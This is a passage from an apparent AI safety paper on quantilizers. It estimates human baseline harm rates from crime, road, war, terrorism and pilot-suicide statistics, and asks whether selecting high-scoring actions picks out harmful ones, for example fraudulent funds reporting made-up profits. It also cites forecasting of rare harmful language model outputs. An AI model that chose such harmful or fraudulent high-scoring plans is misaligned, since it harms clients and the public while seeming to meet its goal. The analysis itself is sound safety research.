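| Complete | 100% | 1,000 |

The method treats failures by the same crew, close in time and in the same place, as completely linked, so a second check under those conditions provides no protection.

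The share of slips that injure someone is therefore hard to estimate, and it surely differs between a pharmacy and a print shop. Suppose that one slip in a thousand escapes every check and seriously harms someone. At one slip per thousand actions, that is one serious injury per million actions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's rate could be at most one per 10,000 actions.

### Misconduct and the acts nobody records

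Unlike a slip, misconduct at work is deliberate, and the person usually tries to hide it. A financial adviser who recommends a bad fund for its commission, or a manager who falsifies accounts, appears in a record only after somebody finds out. Estimating the true rate means dividing the recorded rate by the share of cases that are discovered, and that share is hard to know.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five cases of serious misconduct are recorded per thousand professionals each year, and that only a third of all cases are recorded. The true rate is then 15 per thousand each year. If each professional makes 2,000 decisions a year for clients, misconduct occurs in 7.5 of every million decisions. If only a tenth of cases were recorded, the figure would be 25 per million.

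The recorded rate leaves out undetected cases, so a designer who relied on it would put the ceiling at a third of its true value, and nothing in the theorem would reveal the mistake. The same problem applies to violence and medical errors, although deaths are harder to overlook than fraud.

### The rates side by side

The table shows all of these on one scale. The yearly figures in the SPAR-H rows are based on an assumed 5,000 actions or 500 diagnoses a year. The last two rows use the invented figures above and are only for comparison.

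| Harm | Human rate per person-year | Human rate per million decisions | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Ceiling at q = 0.01 | Ceiling at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide, world, 2024 | 0.000051 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Road death, US, 2025, per 10-mile trip | 0.00013 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |
| Violent conviction, Sweden, 1973–2004 | 0.0049 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 13 | 130 |
| Slip in an action, SPAR-H | 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | No limit |
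| Wrong diagnosis, SPAR-H | 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | No limit | No limit |
| Slip that causes serious injury (invented) | 0.005 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious misconduct (invented) | 0.015 | 7.5 | 75 | 750 | 7,500 |

Even after multiplication by a thousand, the chance of a killing is only 1.4 in a million per decision, a risk that many people might accept for a single decision with ordinary stakes. The ceilings for ordinary slips are useless, because at q = 0.001 the theorem no longer excludes an agent that makes a slip in every action. Most slips are harmless, but the safety of the design would depend on the checks that catch them.

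The rows in between are the difficult ones. Under the invented figures, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that made as many decisions as a human professional could commit up to 1.5 acts of serious misconduct a year. No firm would knowingly employ a person with that record. At q = 0.1, the most it could commit is 0.15 acts a year, or one every six or seven years, which most firms would still find unacceptable.

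If an agent were a hundred times as likely as a human to commit homicide in every decision, its homicide rate would be 510 per 100,000 a year, about 26 times the present rate in Latin America and the Caribbean. The figure per decision is reassuringly low partly because it spreads a year's risk over 36,500 decisions. That makes it misleading for an agent that will work all year rather than make one decision.

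### People under constraint

All the measured rates come from people who live with police, courts, colleagues and limited means. Some of these constraints stop people from attempting a harmful act, which lowers its probability under γ. Others, such as guard rails and second signatures, let the act happen but limit the damage, which lowers its cost. Both effects lower the recorded rates, so we can't tell from those rates how people would behave if either kind of constraint were missing.

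Homicide data provide some evidence about how the available means affect killing. According to the UN Information Service Vienna (2023), the Americas had 15 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021 and Europe had 2.2, and killers used firearms in an estimated 75 percent of homicides in the Americas and 17 percent in Europe. These figures imply that the firearm homicide rate was about 30 times as high in the Americas as in Europe (about 11 per 100,000 against 0.4), while the rate of homicides without firearms was only about twice as high (about 3.8 against 1.8).

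Guns may not explain the whole gap, because gangs bring both guns and reasons to use them, and some people who kill with a gun would otherwise have used a knife. Still, the comparison fits the view that many people are harmless partly because they lack an easy way to kill. The same source reports that competition among gangs can cause sudden, sharp rises in homicide, as in Haiti and Ecuador. A country's people don't change much in a year or two, so its homicide rate must depend on their circumstances as well as their character.

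US driving changed just as abruptly in 2020. According to NHTSA, traffic deaths barely changed between the second quarters of 2019 and 2020, from 9,193 to 9,164, but people drove about a quarter less, so the death rate per mile rose by 31 percent. Drivers may have taken more risks on emptier roads, or the more cautious ones may have stayed home. Either way, a designer who had measured γ in 2019 would have underestimated the danger of driving a year later.

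Constraints can also weaken because they have worked. *The Fallible Engineer*, a 1991 article by Sharon Beder that Kelly and Boring reprint, describes how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The rubber seals in the booster rockets showed signs of failure after three of five flights in 1984 and eight of nine in 1985. Since none of this had stopped a launch, the managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk and inspected less thoroughly than they had at first. A long record without accidents may therefore precede a period of higher risk if people respond to it by taking less care.

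The quantilizer's γ has to describe people under the same constraints that will apply when the agent acts. If a designer asks instead what a person would do with unlimited money and no chance of being caught, official statistics provide very little evidence, because few people have ever been in that position and nobody collects figures on those who have.

### Small harms in nearly every action

Agencies count harms with an identifiable victim. But a large share of what people do also causes pollution, noise or wasted time, spread over so many people that individual victims may not notice. The bound uses an average over all harms, so it includes these too.

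A small harm that happens on every trip can add as much to the baseline as road deaths do. A fatal crash happens once in nine million 10-mile trips, or 0.11 deaths per million. If each death takes away 40 years of life, the expected loss per trip is 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Every trip also produces exhaust, and if that exhaust shortened the lives of everyone downwind by the same combined amount, it would add as much to the baseline as all fatal crashes do.

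A designer who forgot to penalize exhaust would then have a baseline twice as high as the accident figures suggest. But harms of this kind shouldn't grow by the full factor of 1/q, because a quantilizer can't make something more frequent if it already happens every time. Suppose that every action available under γ does at least some fixed amount of harm d. The remaining harm, c(a) − d, is never negative and averages k − d, so the ordinary theorem applies to it. Adding d back gives

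expected hidden cost ≤ d + (k − d)/q.

For the 10-mile trip, d is about 2.3 minutes of life and k about 4.6. At q = 0.01, the ordinary bound is 7.7 hours of life per trip, while this one is 3.9 hours. Exhaust makes up half the harm under imitation but only about 1 percent of the 3.9 hours, and the rest comes from crashes.

Some trips pollute more than others, so a quantilizer could still favor the dirtier ones. But its average harm from exhaust can't exceed the harm from the dirtiest trip. If that trip does five times the average harm, the exhaust can become at most five times as harmful, however small q is. Rare and severe harms therefore come to dominate the ceiling on expected harm as q shrinks, so diffuse harms matter most when q is near 1.

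### Typical actions and average harm

The case for regarding people as safe is strong. At the world's average homicide rate, a person would kill someone about once every 20,000 years on average, and would make some 700 million decisions in that time. Only about one person in 280 would kill anyone in a 70-year lifetime. People also pass up many chances to do harm that nobody would trace to them, which suggests that much of their restraint comes from conscience and habit, not only from fear of the police. Almost any human action drawn at random would be harmless or close to it.

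Even if all of this is true, the bound may still be too high, because it depends on the average harm per action, which can be large even when the typical action is harmless. Suppose one worker does 1 unit of hidden harm with every decision, while another does no harm in 999,999 decisions out of a million and a million units in the remaining one. Both have a baseline of 1, so the ordinary bound at q = 0.01 is 100 for both.

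The second worker is a more dangerous base for a quantilizer, although anyone who watched both for a week would prefer the second, who almost certainly did nothing wrong. A quantilizer based on the first worker can't do more than 1 unit of harm per decision, because all of that worker's actions do the same harm. The second worker's single terrible action may be among the highest-scoring ones, and at q = 0.01 the quantilizer would then take it a hundred times as often as the worker does, for an average of 100 units of harm per decision.

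Human behavior appears to combine small harms in most actions with very large harms in a few. The homicide figures may miss much of the harm from those few, since they weight every killing equally and leave out wars. A single decision that killed a million people would add as much to the average harm as almost two and a half years of homicide worldwide, but the typical action would be no more harmful than before.

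## Can the average harm of rare human catastrophes be known?

If every human decision had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion or so people alive, that risk would add 0.008 expected deaths per decision (8 billion divided by a trillion). Homicide adds about 1.4 deaths per billion decisions, so this risk would add nearly six million times as much to the human baseline cost as homicide does. At q = 0.01, it would raise the quantilizer's cost bound by 0.8 expected deaths per decision.

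Nobody could detect such a chance by watching one person, who would need 27 million years to make a trillion decisions at 100 a day. At the same pace, the world's population makes about 290 trillion decisions a year. If each one carried this risk, humanity would almost certainly not last a week, so the average over all people and decisions must be far below one in a trillion. But for a quantilizer working in a virus laboratory or a defense ministry, the relevant average is the one for people in those positions, who have made far fewer decisions.

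### What a clean record proves

If each action is catastrophic with probability p, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent actions is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n actions without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Dividing by q gives the quantilizer's limit, about 3/(nq).

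| Clean record | Limit on the human rate | Quantilizer's limit at q = 0.01 | Expected deaths per action at that limit, if a catastrophe kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million actions | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 billion actions | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10 million | 2,400 |
| Every human decision since 1945 (about 15 quadrillion) | 2 in 10 quadrillion | 2 in 100 trillion | 0.00016 |

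A billion actions without an incident would be good evidence about a harm that kills one person, but almost worthless as evidence about a harm that kills everyone. Even in the last row, which assumes an average population of 5 billion, the ceiling on expected deaths is over a thousand times the ceiling for homicide at the same q.

The reasoning behind the last row is also flawed. If someone had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count, so survivors will always find that this has never happened, however high the risk was. The reasoning works better for a disaster that kills half of humanity, because plenty of people would be left to record it. The figures in the last column would then be half as large.

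The limit 3/(nq) can also be derived without the theorem. Of a million observed actions, 10,000 rank in the top 1% by U, and applying the rule of three to those 10,000 alone gives the same limit of 3 in 10,000. The other 990,000 clean actions therefore do not strengthen the guarantee at q = 0.01.

Besides counting past outcomes, we can consider whether an action could plausibly cause a catastrophe. We don't need a large sample to believe that choosing a sandwich won't end the world, because no plausible mechanism connects the two. For most human actions, this kind of knowledge supports a far lower rate than 3/n. It helps least with people who handle viruses or weapons, because their actions could cause a catastrophe and the main protection is their own care and good intentions.

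### When the average has no limit

Catastrophes also vary in size, and for some kinds of harm a few very large events make up much or most of the total. These heavy-tailed distributions are usually modeled with a power law, in which the probability of an event with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum size. The larger α is, the faster the probability falls as size increases.

We can see how α affects the average by sorting events into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on. Events in each band are 10^(α − 1) times rarer than those in the band below but ten times as deadly, so the band's total deaths are 10^(2 − α) times those of the band below.

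| Exponent α | Deaths from each band, relative to the band below | Average deaths per event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 times as many | Finite |
| 2 | Equally many | Infinite |
| 1.53 | 3 times as many | Infinite |

When α is 2 or lower, the bands never shrink, so their sum is infinite. The human baseline cost would then be infinite, and so would the cost bound, which is the baseline divided by q. The bound would still be true, but it would put no limit on the agent's expected cost, even at q = 1, where the agent only imitates people.

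A sample from such a distribution always has a finite average, which makes the problem easy to miss. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with a country where heights follow a power law but have the same average as American heights. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people one by one would find long runs of tiny people and grow confident that the average was low, until a single giant raised it drastically.

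### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001, were an outlier compared with other terrorism. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which had 2,749 deaths in their data; the largest remaining attack had about 500. They then drew a random sample from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the large ones, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 or more people. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

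A power law gave a chance of 30 percent, or 35 percent when the minimum size was also allowed to vary. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19 and 11 percent. The data weren't sufficient to establish which curve was right, but the estimates span a fairly narrow range for an event nearly six times larger than anything in the remaining data.

Their exponent was 2.4 for attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the average is finite. These attacks would kill about 35 people on average. Only about one in 2,600 would be at least as deadly as the New York attack, but these would account for roughly a tenth of the deaths. If all human harm were distributed like this, designers could estimate the human baseline cost reasonably well from a long record.

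The exponent for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, was 1.93, with a standard error of 0.04. This is just inside the range where the average is infinite. International attacks made up 12 percent of the total, and any mixture that includes a group with an infinite average also has an infinite average. So the exponent of 2.4, which implies a finite average, may describe the common attacks better than the largest ones.

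The method assumes that all attacks are independent draws from one unchanging process. Statisticians who discussed the work questioned this assumption, according to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013). Clauset and Woodard note that their data already include the effects of efforts to prevent attacks. Their figures therefore describe terrorism under past prevention efforts, and would be too low for a world with weaker ones.

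### Wars

For wars between states, the exponent is well below 2. Clauset analyzed 95 of these wars from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated an exponent of 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. *Hypothetical Control of Fatal Quarrel Variability* reports other estimates of 1.8 for conventional wars, also below 2, and 2.5 for global terrorism, which is above it. Civil wars have included fewer very large conflicts than interstate wars, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), so the exponent for interstate wars shouldn't be applied to all organized violence.

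The small number of large wars since 1945 is weak evidence that people have become less dangerous. Clauset counted 19 large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths each) from 1823 to 1939 and only 5 from 1940 to 2003. But when he simulated a world in which the risk never changed, a stretch at least that quiet appeared 62 percent of the time. The pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be good evidence of a lower risk.

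Clauset's model assumes that new wars start at a constant rate, and the dates of wars worldwide fit this assumption. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues found in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law. They explain this with a model that treats each pair of countries separately. Under a power law, very long gaps are fairly common, so a long peace between two countries is weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies.

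The true average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this cap to estimate the average. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each and rescaled each toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1 percent of humanity counts as 72 million deaths. A curve fitted directly to these tolls had an infinite average. They therefore applied a logarithmic formula that hardly changes ordinary tolls but moves the cap to infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the transformed tolls, then converted it back to estimate the average.

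For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, this average was 36.9 million, about twice the 17.7 million average of the recorded tolls. With other minimum sizes, the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 2.9. The method seems robust to gaps in the historical record. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, the fitted exponent stayed in the infinite-average range more than 99 percent of the time. Averaging past tolls therefore probably underestimates the expected harm of a war by a factor of two or more.

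A cap makes the average finite but doesn't make it easy to estimate. With Clauset's exponent and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the average war above his minimum size would kill 5.6 million people. About 95 percent of that figure comes from wars larger than the Second World War, and nobody has observed a war that large. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes the average to 11 million or 2.8 million. If wars couldn't exceed the Second World War, the average would be about 300,000.

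We can convert these averages into deaths per decision. Wars above the minimum size began about every 3.6 years in Clauset's data. At an average of 5.6 million deaths each, they would kill 1.6 million people a year, about four times as many as homicide does. Spread over all the decisions people make, that is around 5 deaths per billion decisions, or about 0.3 per billion with the lower cap. On either figure, an average person still looks like a fairly safe base.

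But average people don't start wars. If 200 national leaders were responsible for all wars and each made 100 decisions a day, the higher estimate would be 0.2 deaths per decision, and the ceiling at q = 0.01 would be about 21 deaths. The lower estimate would still give a ceiling of more than one death per decision. So the baseline is much higher for a base distribution made up of leaders, and it is uncertain by a factor of nearly 20.

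### Pilots who crashed on purpose

Airline pilots are among the few ordinary workers who can kill more than a hundred people in a few minutes. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 crashed his plane and killed 150 people. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report* (2016), France's Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA) concluded that he had acted deliberately, having decided to commit suicide while alone in the cockpit.

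Bloomberg data published by The Japan Times (2022) count four murder-suicides by airline pilots since 2013, with 554 deaths. The count includes a China Eastern crash in March 2022 that preliminary evidence suggested was deliberate. All other causes killed 1,745 people on Western-built jets from 2012 to 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Murder-Suicides by Pilots Are Increasing Share of Aviation Fatalities* (2022). Deliberate crashes now account for a larger share of deaths because planes have become more reliable and pilots make fewer errors.

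If airlines made about 30 million flights a year, four crashes in nine years is roughly one per 70 million flights. Even though that rate is low, the bound at q = 0.01 allows up to 100 times that rate, which is one crash per 700,000 flights, or more than 40 a year.

No individual pilot's record could reveal this risk in advance. After 10,000 flights without incident, the rule of three still allows a rate as high as 3 in 10,000 flights. Other evidence about the person hasn't helped much either. In *Suicide and murder-suicide involving aircraft*, Kenedi, Friedman and colleagues (2016) searched medical and aviation databases covering 60 years and identified 65 suicides and 13 murder-suicides by pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Clear Pattern*, they found no pattern of motives that would identify likely perpetrators. Drugs or alcohol played a role in almost half of the suicides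 but not in the murder-suicides. The BEA found that information on earlier cases was limited and that existing data gave no accurate picture of the in-flight risk from mental illness.

The rate also varies over time. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* reports that suicides by aircraft among US pilots were 3.68 times as frequent in the year after September 11, 2001.

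A rough comparison suggests that airline pilots are about as likely as other people to commit murder-suicide but have the means to kill many more. In Switzerland in 2001, 0.10 people per 100,000 killed someone and then themselves, according to *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety*. If the world has about 300,000 airline pilots, four cases in nine years is 0.15 per 100,000 a year. The Swiss cases had an average of 2.5 victims, while the crashes killed an average of nearly 140 people.

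Both rates come from a handful of cases, and the number of pilots is a guess. In most murder-suicides the victims are family members or close acquaintances, whereas the pilots killed strangers. Still, the figures are consistent with a small, fairly constant share of people being willing to kill others as they die, and with the number of victims depending mostly on the means available to them.

### Nuclear alarms and laboratory escapes

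No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The rule of three uses those 81 years to set an upper limit of 3.7 percent on the yearly chance of nuclear war. If such a war would kill 100 million people, the record is compatible with up to 3.7 million expected deaths a year, about nine times the number of homicide deaths.

Near misses provide some more information. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, but another officer might not have made the same decision. A base distribution drawn from all the officers who could have been on duty that night would include any who would have reported an attack.

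One could estimate the rate of nuclear war by multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that each ends in war. Suppose there were ten near misses in 80 years. We should then expect one war every 800 years if each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, or one every 80 years if the chance was 10 percent. Historians can count near misses, but the chance that one would have led to war is a judgment about events that didn't happen, and most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from that judgment.

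Laboratory accidents vary enormously in how much harm they do. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 1978, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham that kept the virus. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, and health workers stopped the smallpox outbreak almost at once. A similar accident with a virus that spreads easily could kill millions. Even if we knew exactly how many laboratory accidents had happened, we would not know the average harm per accident, because that average depends mostly on an outbreak much larger than these.

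### If mass killing were easy

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if technology made mass destruction easy, for example if anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions of people. In an Aeon essay, he and Matthew van der Merwe argue that human character and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any destructive act, some fraction of people would choose it, whether from ideological hatred or a wish to destroy. They call this fraction the "apocalyptic residual" and leave open whether technology will ever give these people the means.

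The argument matters for a quantilizer because the size of this group is the m in the earlier mixture formula. Suppose that one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could. Giving the means to one randomly chosen person would cause 800 expected deaths, and the ceiling for a quantilizer based on such people would be 80,000 at q = 0.01. If the share were one in ten billion, the expected deaths would fall to 0.8, and probably no one alive today would do it. To show by the rule of three that the share is below one in ten million, we would need 30 million people who had the means and didn't use them. Almost nobody has ever had the means, so the absence of such killings is very weak evidence about how many people are willing.

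The pilots are probably the closest test available, and they support Bostrom's claim that the group isn't empty. But they don't show how many people want mass destruction. The Germanwings co-pilot was suicidal, and he may have disregarded his passengers' lives rather than wanted to kill as many people as possible. Someone who kills everyone also kills their own family and destroys any cause they believe in, which removes many of the usual motives for violence. The share willing to do that could be thousands of times smaller than the share of suicidal pilots who crash a full plane.

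There is also some doubt about whether the means to cause great harm are spreading. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that many people in technology believe individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. Its author had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. This is a fair objection to the claim that ordinary people are becoming more dangerous, but it is less relevant to an AI system whose designers deliberately give it means that few people have.

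### Forecasting what a sample doesn't contain

The rule of three counts each action only as catastrophic or not. A system with the true human distribution γ would have more information, because γ includes the probability that a person would have done something terrible in a given situation, even when they didn't. It could therefore distinguish between situations in which the person did nothing terrible, since a probability of one in a thousand is much more worrying than one in a billion.

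Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this kind of information to predict failures in language models. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can occur many times after release. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show a particular harmful behavior, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. Many queries that the model nearly always refuses have a small but measurable p.

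They then convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores. In many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the scores are high enough. They fit that line and extend it to estimate the highest p they should expect among, say, 100,000 queries. This method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that Cirillo and Taleb applied to wars.

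The method used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, it underestimated the highest p 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores, including those of typical queries, underestimated it 72 percent of the time. This supports the suspicion that typical behavior is a poor guide to the worst behavior, at least in these models.

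A designer could do something similar with γ by taking a thousand situations, finding the probability of a catastrophic act in each, and extrapolating. This would be much more informative than observing a thousand actions without a catastrophe. But Jones and colleagues show that their forecasts work over at most three orders of magnitude, which would take the designer from a thousand situations to a million. Reaching one in a trillion would require another six. Their method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it would give no warning of a situation unlike any in the sample, such as Petrov's night on duty.

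It also requires a test for the harmful behavior, so someone has to decide beforehand which acts count as catastrophic, whereas the cost bound needs no such list. Such a forecast could give a designer a usable estimate of k for chlorine gas or deliberate crashes, but it would leave out any catastrophe not on the list.

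## Does selecting for the goal pick out the harmful part of human behavior?

A designer who knew the human baseline cost exactly still wouldn't know how much harm a quantilizer does. The factor 1/q is a worst case, in which all of the baseline's harm comes from actions in the top q by U. The share that actually comes from those actions depends on whether high-scoring actions are also the harmful ones, which differs from task to task.

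### The exact cost

Let w(a) be the fraction of action a's human probability that a quantilizer keeps. This is 1 above its cutoff, 0 below it, and possibly something in between for an action right at the cutoff. The quantilizer then takes action a with probability w(a)γ(a)/q, so

expected hidden cost = (1/q) × Σ w(a)γ(a)c(a).

The sum is the part of the human baseline cost that comes from the top q. Let h(q) be that part as a fraction of the whole baseline k. Then

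expected hidden cost = k × h(q)/q.

The bound follows from this equation because h(q) can't exceed 1. The multiplier h(q)/q is the average harm of an action in the top q, divided by the average harm of all human actions.

Suppose that 30 of every million human plans are disastrous and that q = 0.1, so the quantilizer draws from the best 100,000. The result depends on where the 30 rank:

| Rank of the 30 disastrous plans | Number in the top tenth | h(0.1) | Multiplier | Chance of disaster, per million draws |
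|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the top tenth | 30 | 1 | 10 | 300 |
| Spread evenly over the ranking | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 30 |
| All below the top tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If harm is unrelated to rank, h(q) = q for every q, and a quantilizer is exactly as dangerous as the human it copies. If disasters come mostly from bungled plans that also score badly, quantilizing is safer than imitation. Real tasks will mostly fall between these cases. For example, if 6 of the 30 are in the top tenth, the risk doubles.

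Estimating h(q) gives up part of the theorem's appeal, because the designer has to observe a particular harm and measure how it relates to U. An estimate for car crashes gives no information about fraud. For harms nobody has thought of, 1/q remains the only limit.

### Fast drivers

Driving is a good test case because researchers have measured both the harm and something close to how U would rank trips. Suppose U rewards only short driving times, and trips differ only in speed. Then ranking trips by U is the same as ranking them by speed, fastest first.

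*Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) compared 151 cars that had crashed in 60 km/h zones in Adelaide, Australia, with 604 cars that hadn't. Investigators went to each crash and reconstructed the car's speed. They then used a laser gun to measure the speed of cars passing the same spot in the same direction, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. The risk of a crash that hurt somebody doubled with each 5 km/h above 60.

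Crash risk rises steeply with speed, but few people drive much faster than everyone else. *Casualty crash reductions from reducing various levels of speeding* (Doecke, Kloeden and McLean, 2011) combined the Adelaide risk curve with a survey of actual speeds. On the city's 50 km/h roads, 3.19 percent of vehicles were traveling at 55 km/h and 0.49 percent at 65. Cars at 65 are about three times as likely to crash as cars at 55, but they are so much rarer that they account for less than half as many crashes.

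To calculate h(q), we need the full distribution of speeds. *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries of measures influencing speed* (Elvik, 2019) gives one for Norwegian roads with an 80 km/h limit. Speeds there are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 76.1 km/h and a standard deviation of 7.2 km/h. In Elvik's model, the death rate is proportional to e^(0.08v), where v is the speed in km/h, so it rises by about 8 percent with each extra km/h.

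Weighting each speed by its death rate gives another bell curve of the same width, shifted upward by 0.08 × 7.2², or 4.1 km/h. The share of this curve above a given speed is h(q), the share of deaths that drivers above that speed account for.

| q | Slowest driver kept (km/h) | Share of deaths, h(q) | Actual multiplier | Worst case, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.3 | 24% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 92.8 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 100 |
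| 0.001 | 98.3 | 0.6% | 6.0 | 1,000 |

Elvik's own figures, which divide drivers into twelve bands and stop at three standard deviations from the mean, imply 2.4 for the fastest 10 percent and 3.7 for the fastest 1 percent. If the same multiplier held for the American trips discussed earlier, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one death per 2.3 million trips, compared with one per 91,000 at the theorem's ceiling.

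Less severe harms rise less steeply with speed, so selecting for speed increases the worst outcomes the most. Elvik uses 0.06 in place of 0.08 for serious injuries and 0.04 for slight ones, which gives multipliers of 2.9 and 2.1 at q = 0.01.

Adelaide's city roads look more dangerous. A bell curve fitted to the two survey figures above has a mean of 47.5 km/h and a standard deviation of 8.2. With the Adelaide risk curve, the fastest 10 percent of drivers would account for about 31 percent of casualty crashes and the fastest 1 percent for about 8 percent, giving multipliers of 3 and 8. This estimate is rough. *Reanalysis of Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement in Adelaide* (Kloeden, McLean and Glonek, 2002) found that the risk curve fitted well between 60 and 80 km/h but had little data outside that range, and most drivers on these roads go slower than 60. Real roads may also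 have more extreme speeders than a bell curve predicts.

Both estimates leave out causes of crashes other than speed. *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement* (Kloeden, Ponte and McLean, 2001) reports that a blood alcohol level of 0.05 roughly doubles the risk of a crash, as much as driving 5 km/h faster in the city or 10 km/h faster in the country. Drunk driving raises the multiplier only if drunk drivers are faster than sober ones, because otherwise ranking by speed doesn't select them. Much of the harm also comes from drivers who aren't near the top of the ranking. *Speeding insights from the CASR EDR study* (Elsegood, Doecke and Ponte, 2021) used data recorders in crashed vehicles and found that 36.1 percent of those moving at a freely chosen speed had been speeding just before the crash, so nearly two-thirds had not.

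A real quantilizer would also choose among plans that differ in more than speed. Some trips are quick because the driver knows a better route, which would lower the multiplier, and others because the driver ran a red light.

### When a weak link is enough

The multiplier is small in Elvik's model because the death rate varies so little between drivers. Even the fastest 0.6 percent have a death rate less than five times that of someone driving at the mean speed, and a quantilizer can't do more harm on average than the most harmful actions it can choose from. The link between rank and harm could hardly be stronger, since the death rate in the model depends only on speed. These figures therefore don't show that selection is usually mild.

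Other harms vary far more. Suppose the logarithm of an action's harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so one standard deviation multiplies the harm by about 150. The average harm is then about 270,000 times the harm of a typical action. Suppose also that actions' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation ρ with this logarithm. By the same reasoning as for speed, h(q) is the share of the score curve that lies above the cutoff after we shift the curve up by 5ρ standard deviations.

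| Correlation between score and log harm | Multiplier at q = 0.1 | Multiplier at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 57 |

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in log harm, and someone watching people work might not notice it. Yet it raises the multiplier more here than the perfect link between speed and danger does in Norway. With a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is more than half its worst-case value of 1/q. So for harms with heavy tails, it seems unwise to count on a multiplier much below 1/q without good evidence that high scores and harm are unrelated.

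The same sensitivity can also reduce risk, since a correlation of −0.2 makes a quantilizer with q = 0.01 more than twenty times safer than imitation. A negative correlation could arise on tasks where competent people both score well and avoid disasters.

### Traders who report high profits

Selecting for the goal is riskier in finance than in driving, because a trader can raise the reported profit by lying about it. Suppose U is the profit a fund reports, and the hidden cost is what clients lose when the report turns out to be false. Imagine 1,000 funds ranked by U. 990 are honest and can expect to earn between 5 and 9 percent a year, though luck moves their results up or down by 15 percentage points in a typical year. The other 10 make up their figures and report 12 percent every year.

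In any one year, about 370 of the honest funds will report more than 12 percent, so the frauds will rank well below the top tenth. But a quantilizer ranks plans by their average result, which removes the luck of a single year. No honest plan has an average return above 9 percent, so the ten frauds take the top ten places. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer draws only from them, so h(q) = 1 and the multiplier is the full 100.

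Bernard Madoff's fund, the largest known fraud of this kind, fits the pattern. It reported gains of roughly 10 percent a year, with hardly a losing month, until it collapsed in December 2008. Many honest funds did better in a good year, but very few honest strategies could be expected to match those returns year after year. Statistics on the funds with the highest returns in a given year could therefore greatly understate the overlap between profit and fraud that a quantilizer would encounter.

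Plans with hidden risks can rank highly even when nobody lies. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes earns a steady income until a crash, then loses a great deal. If U is the trader's true average profit, it includes the trader's own losses but may leave out those of clients and lenders. If the designers estimate U from a run of quiet years, the estimate leaves out crash losses altogether, and plans to sell this insurance rank higher.

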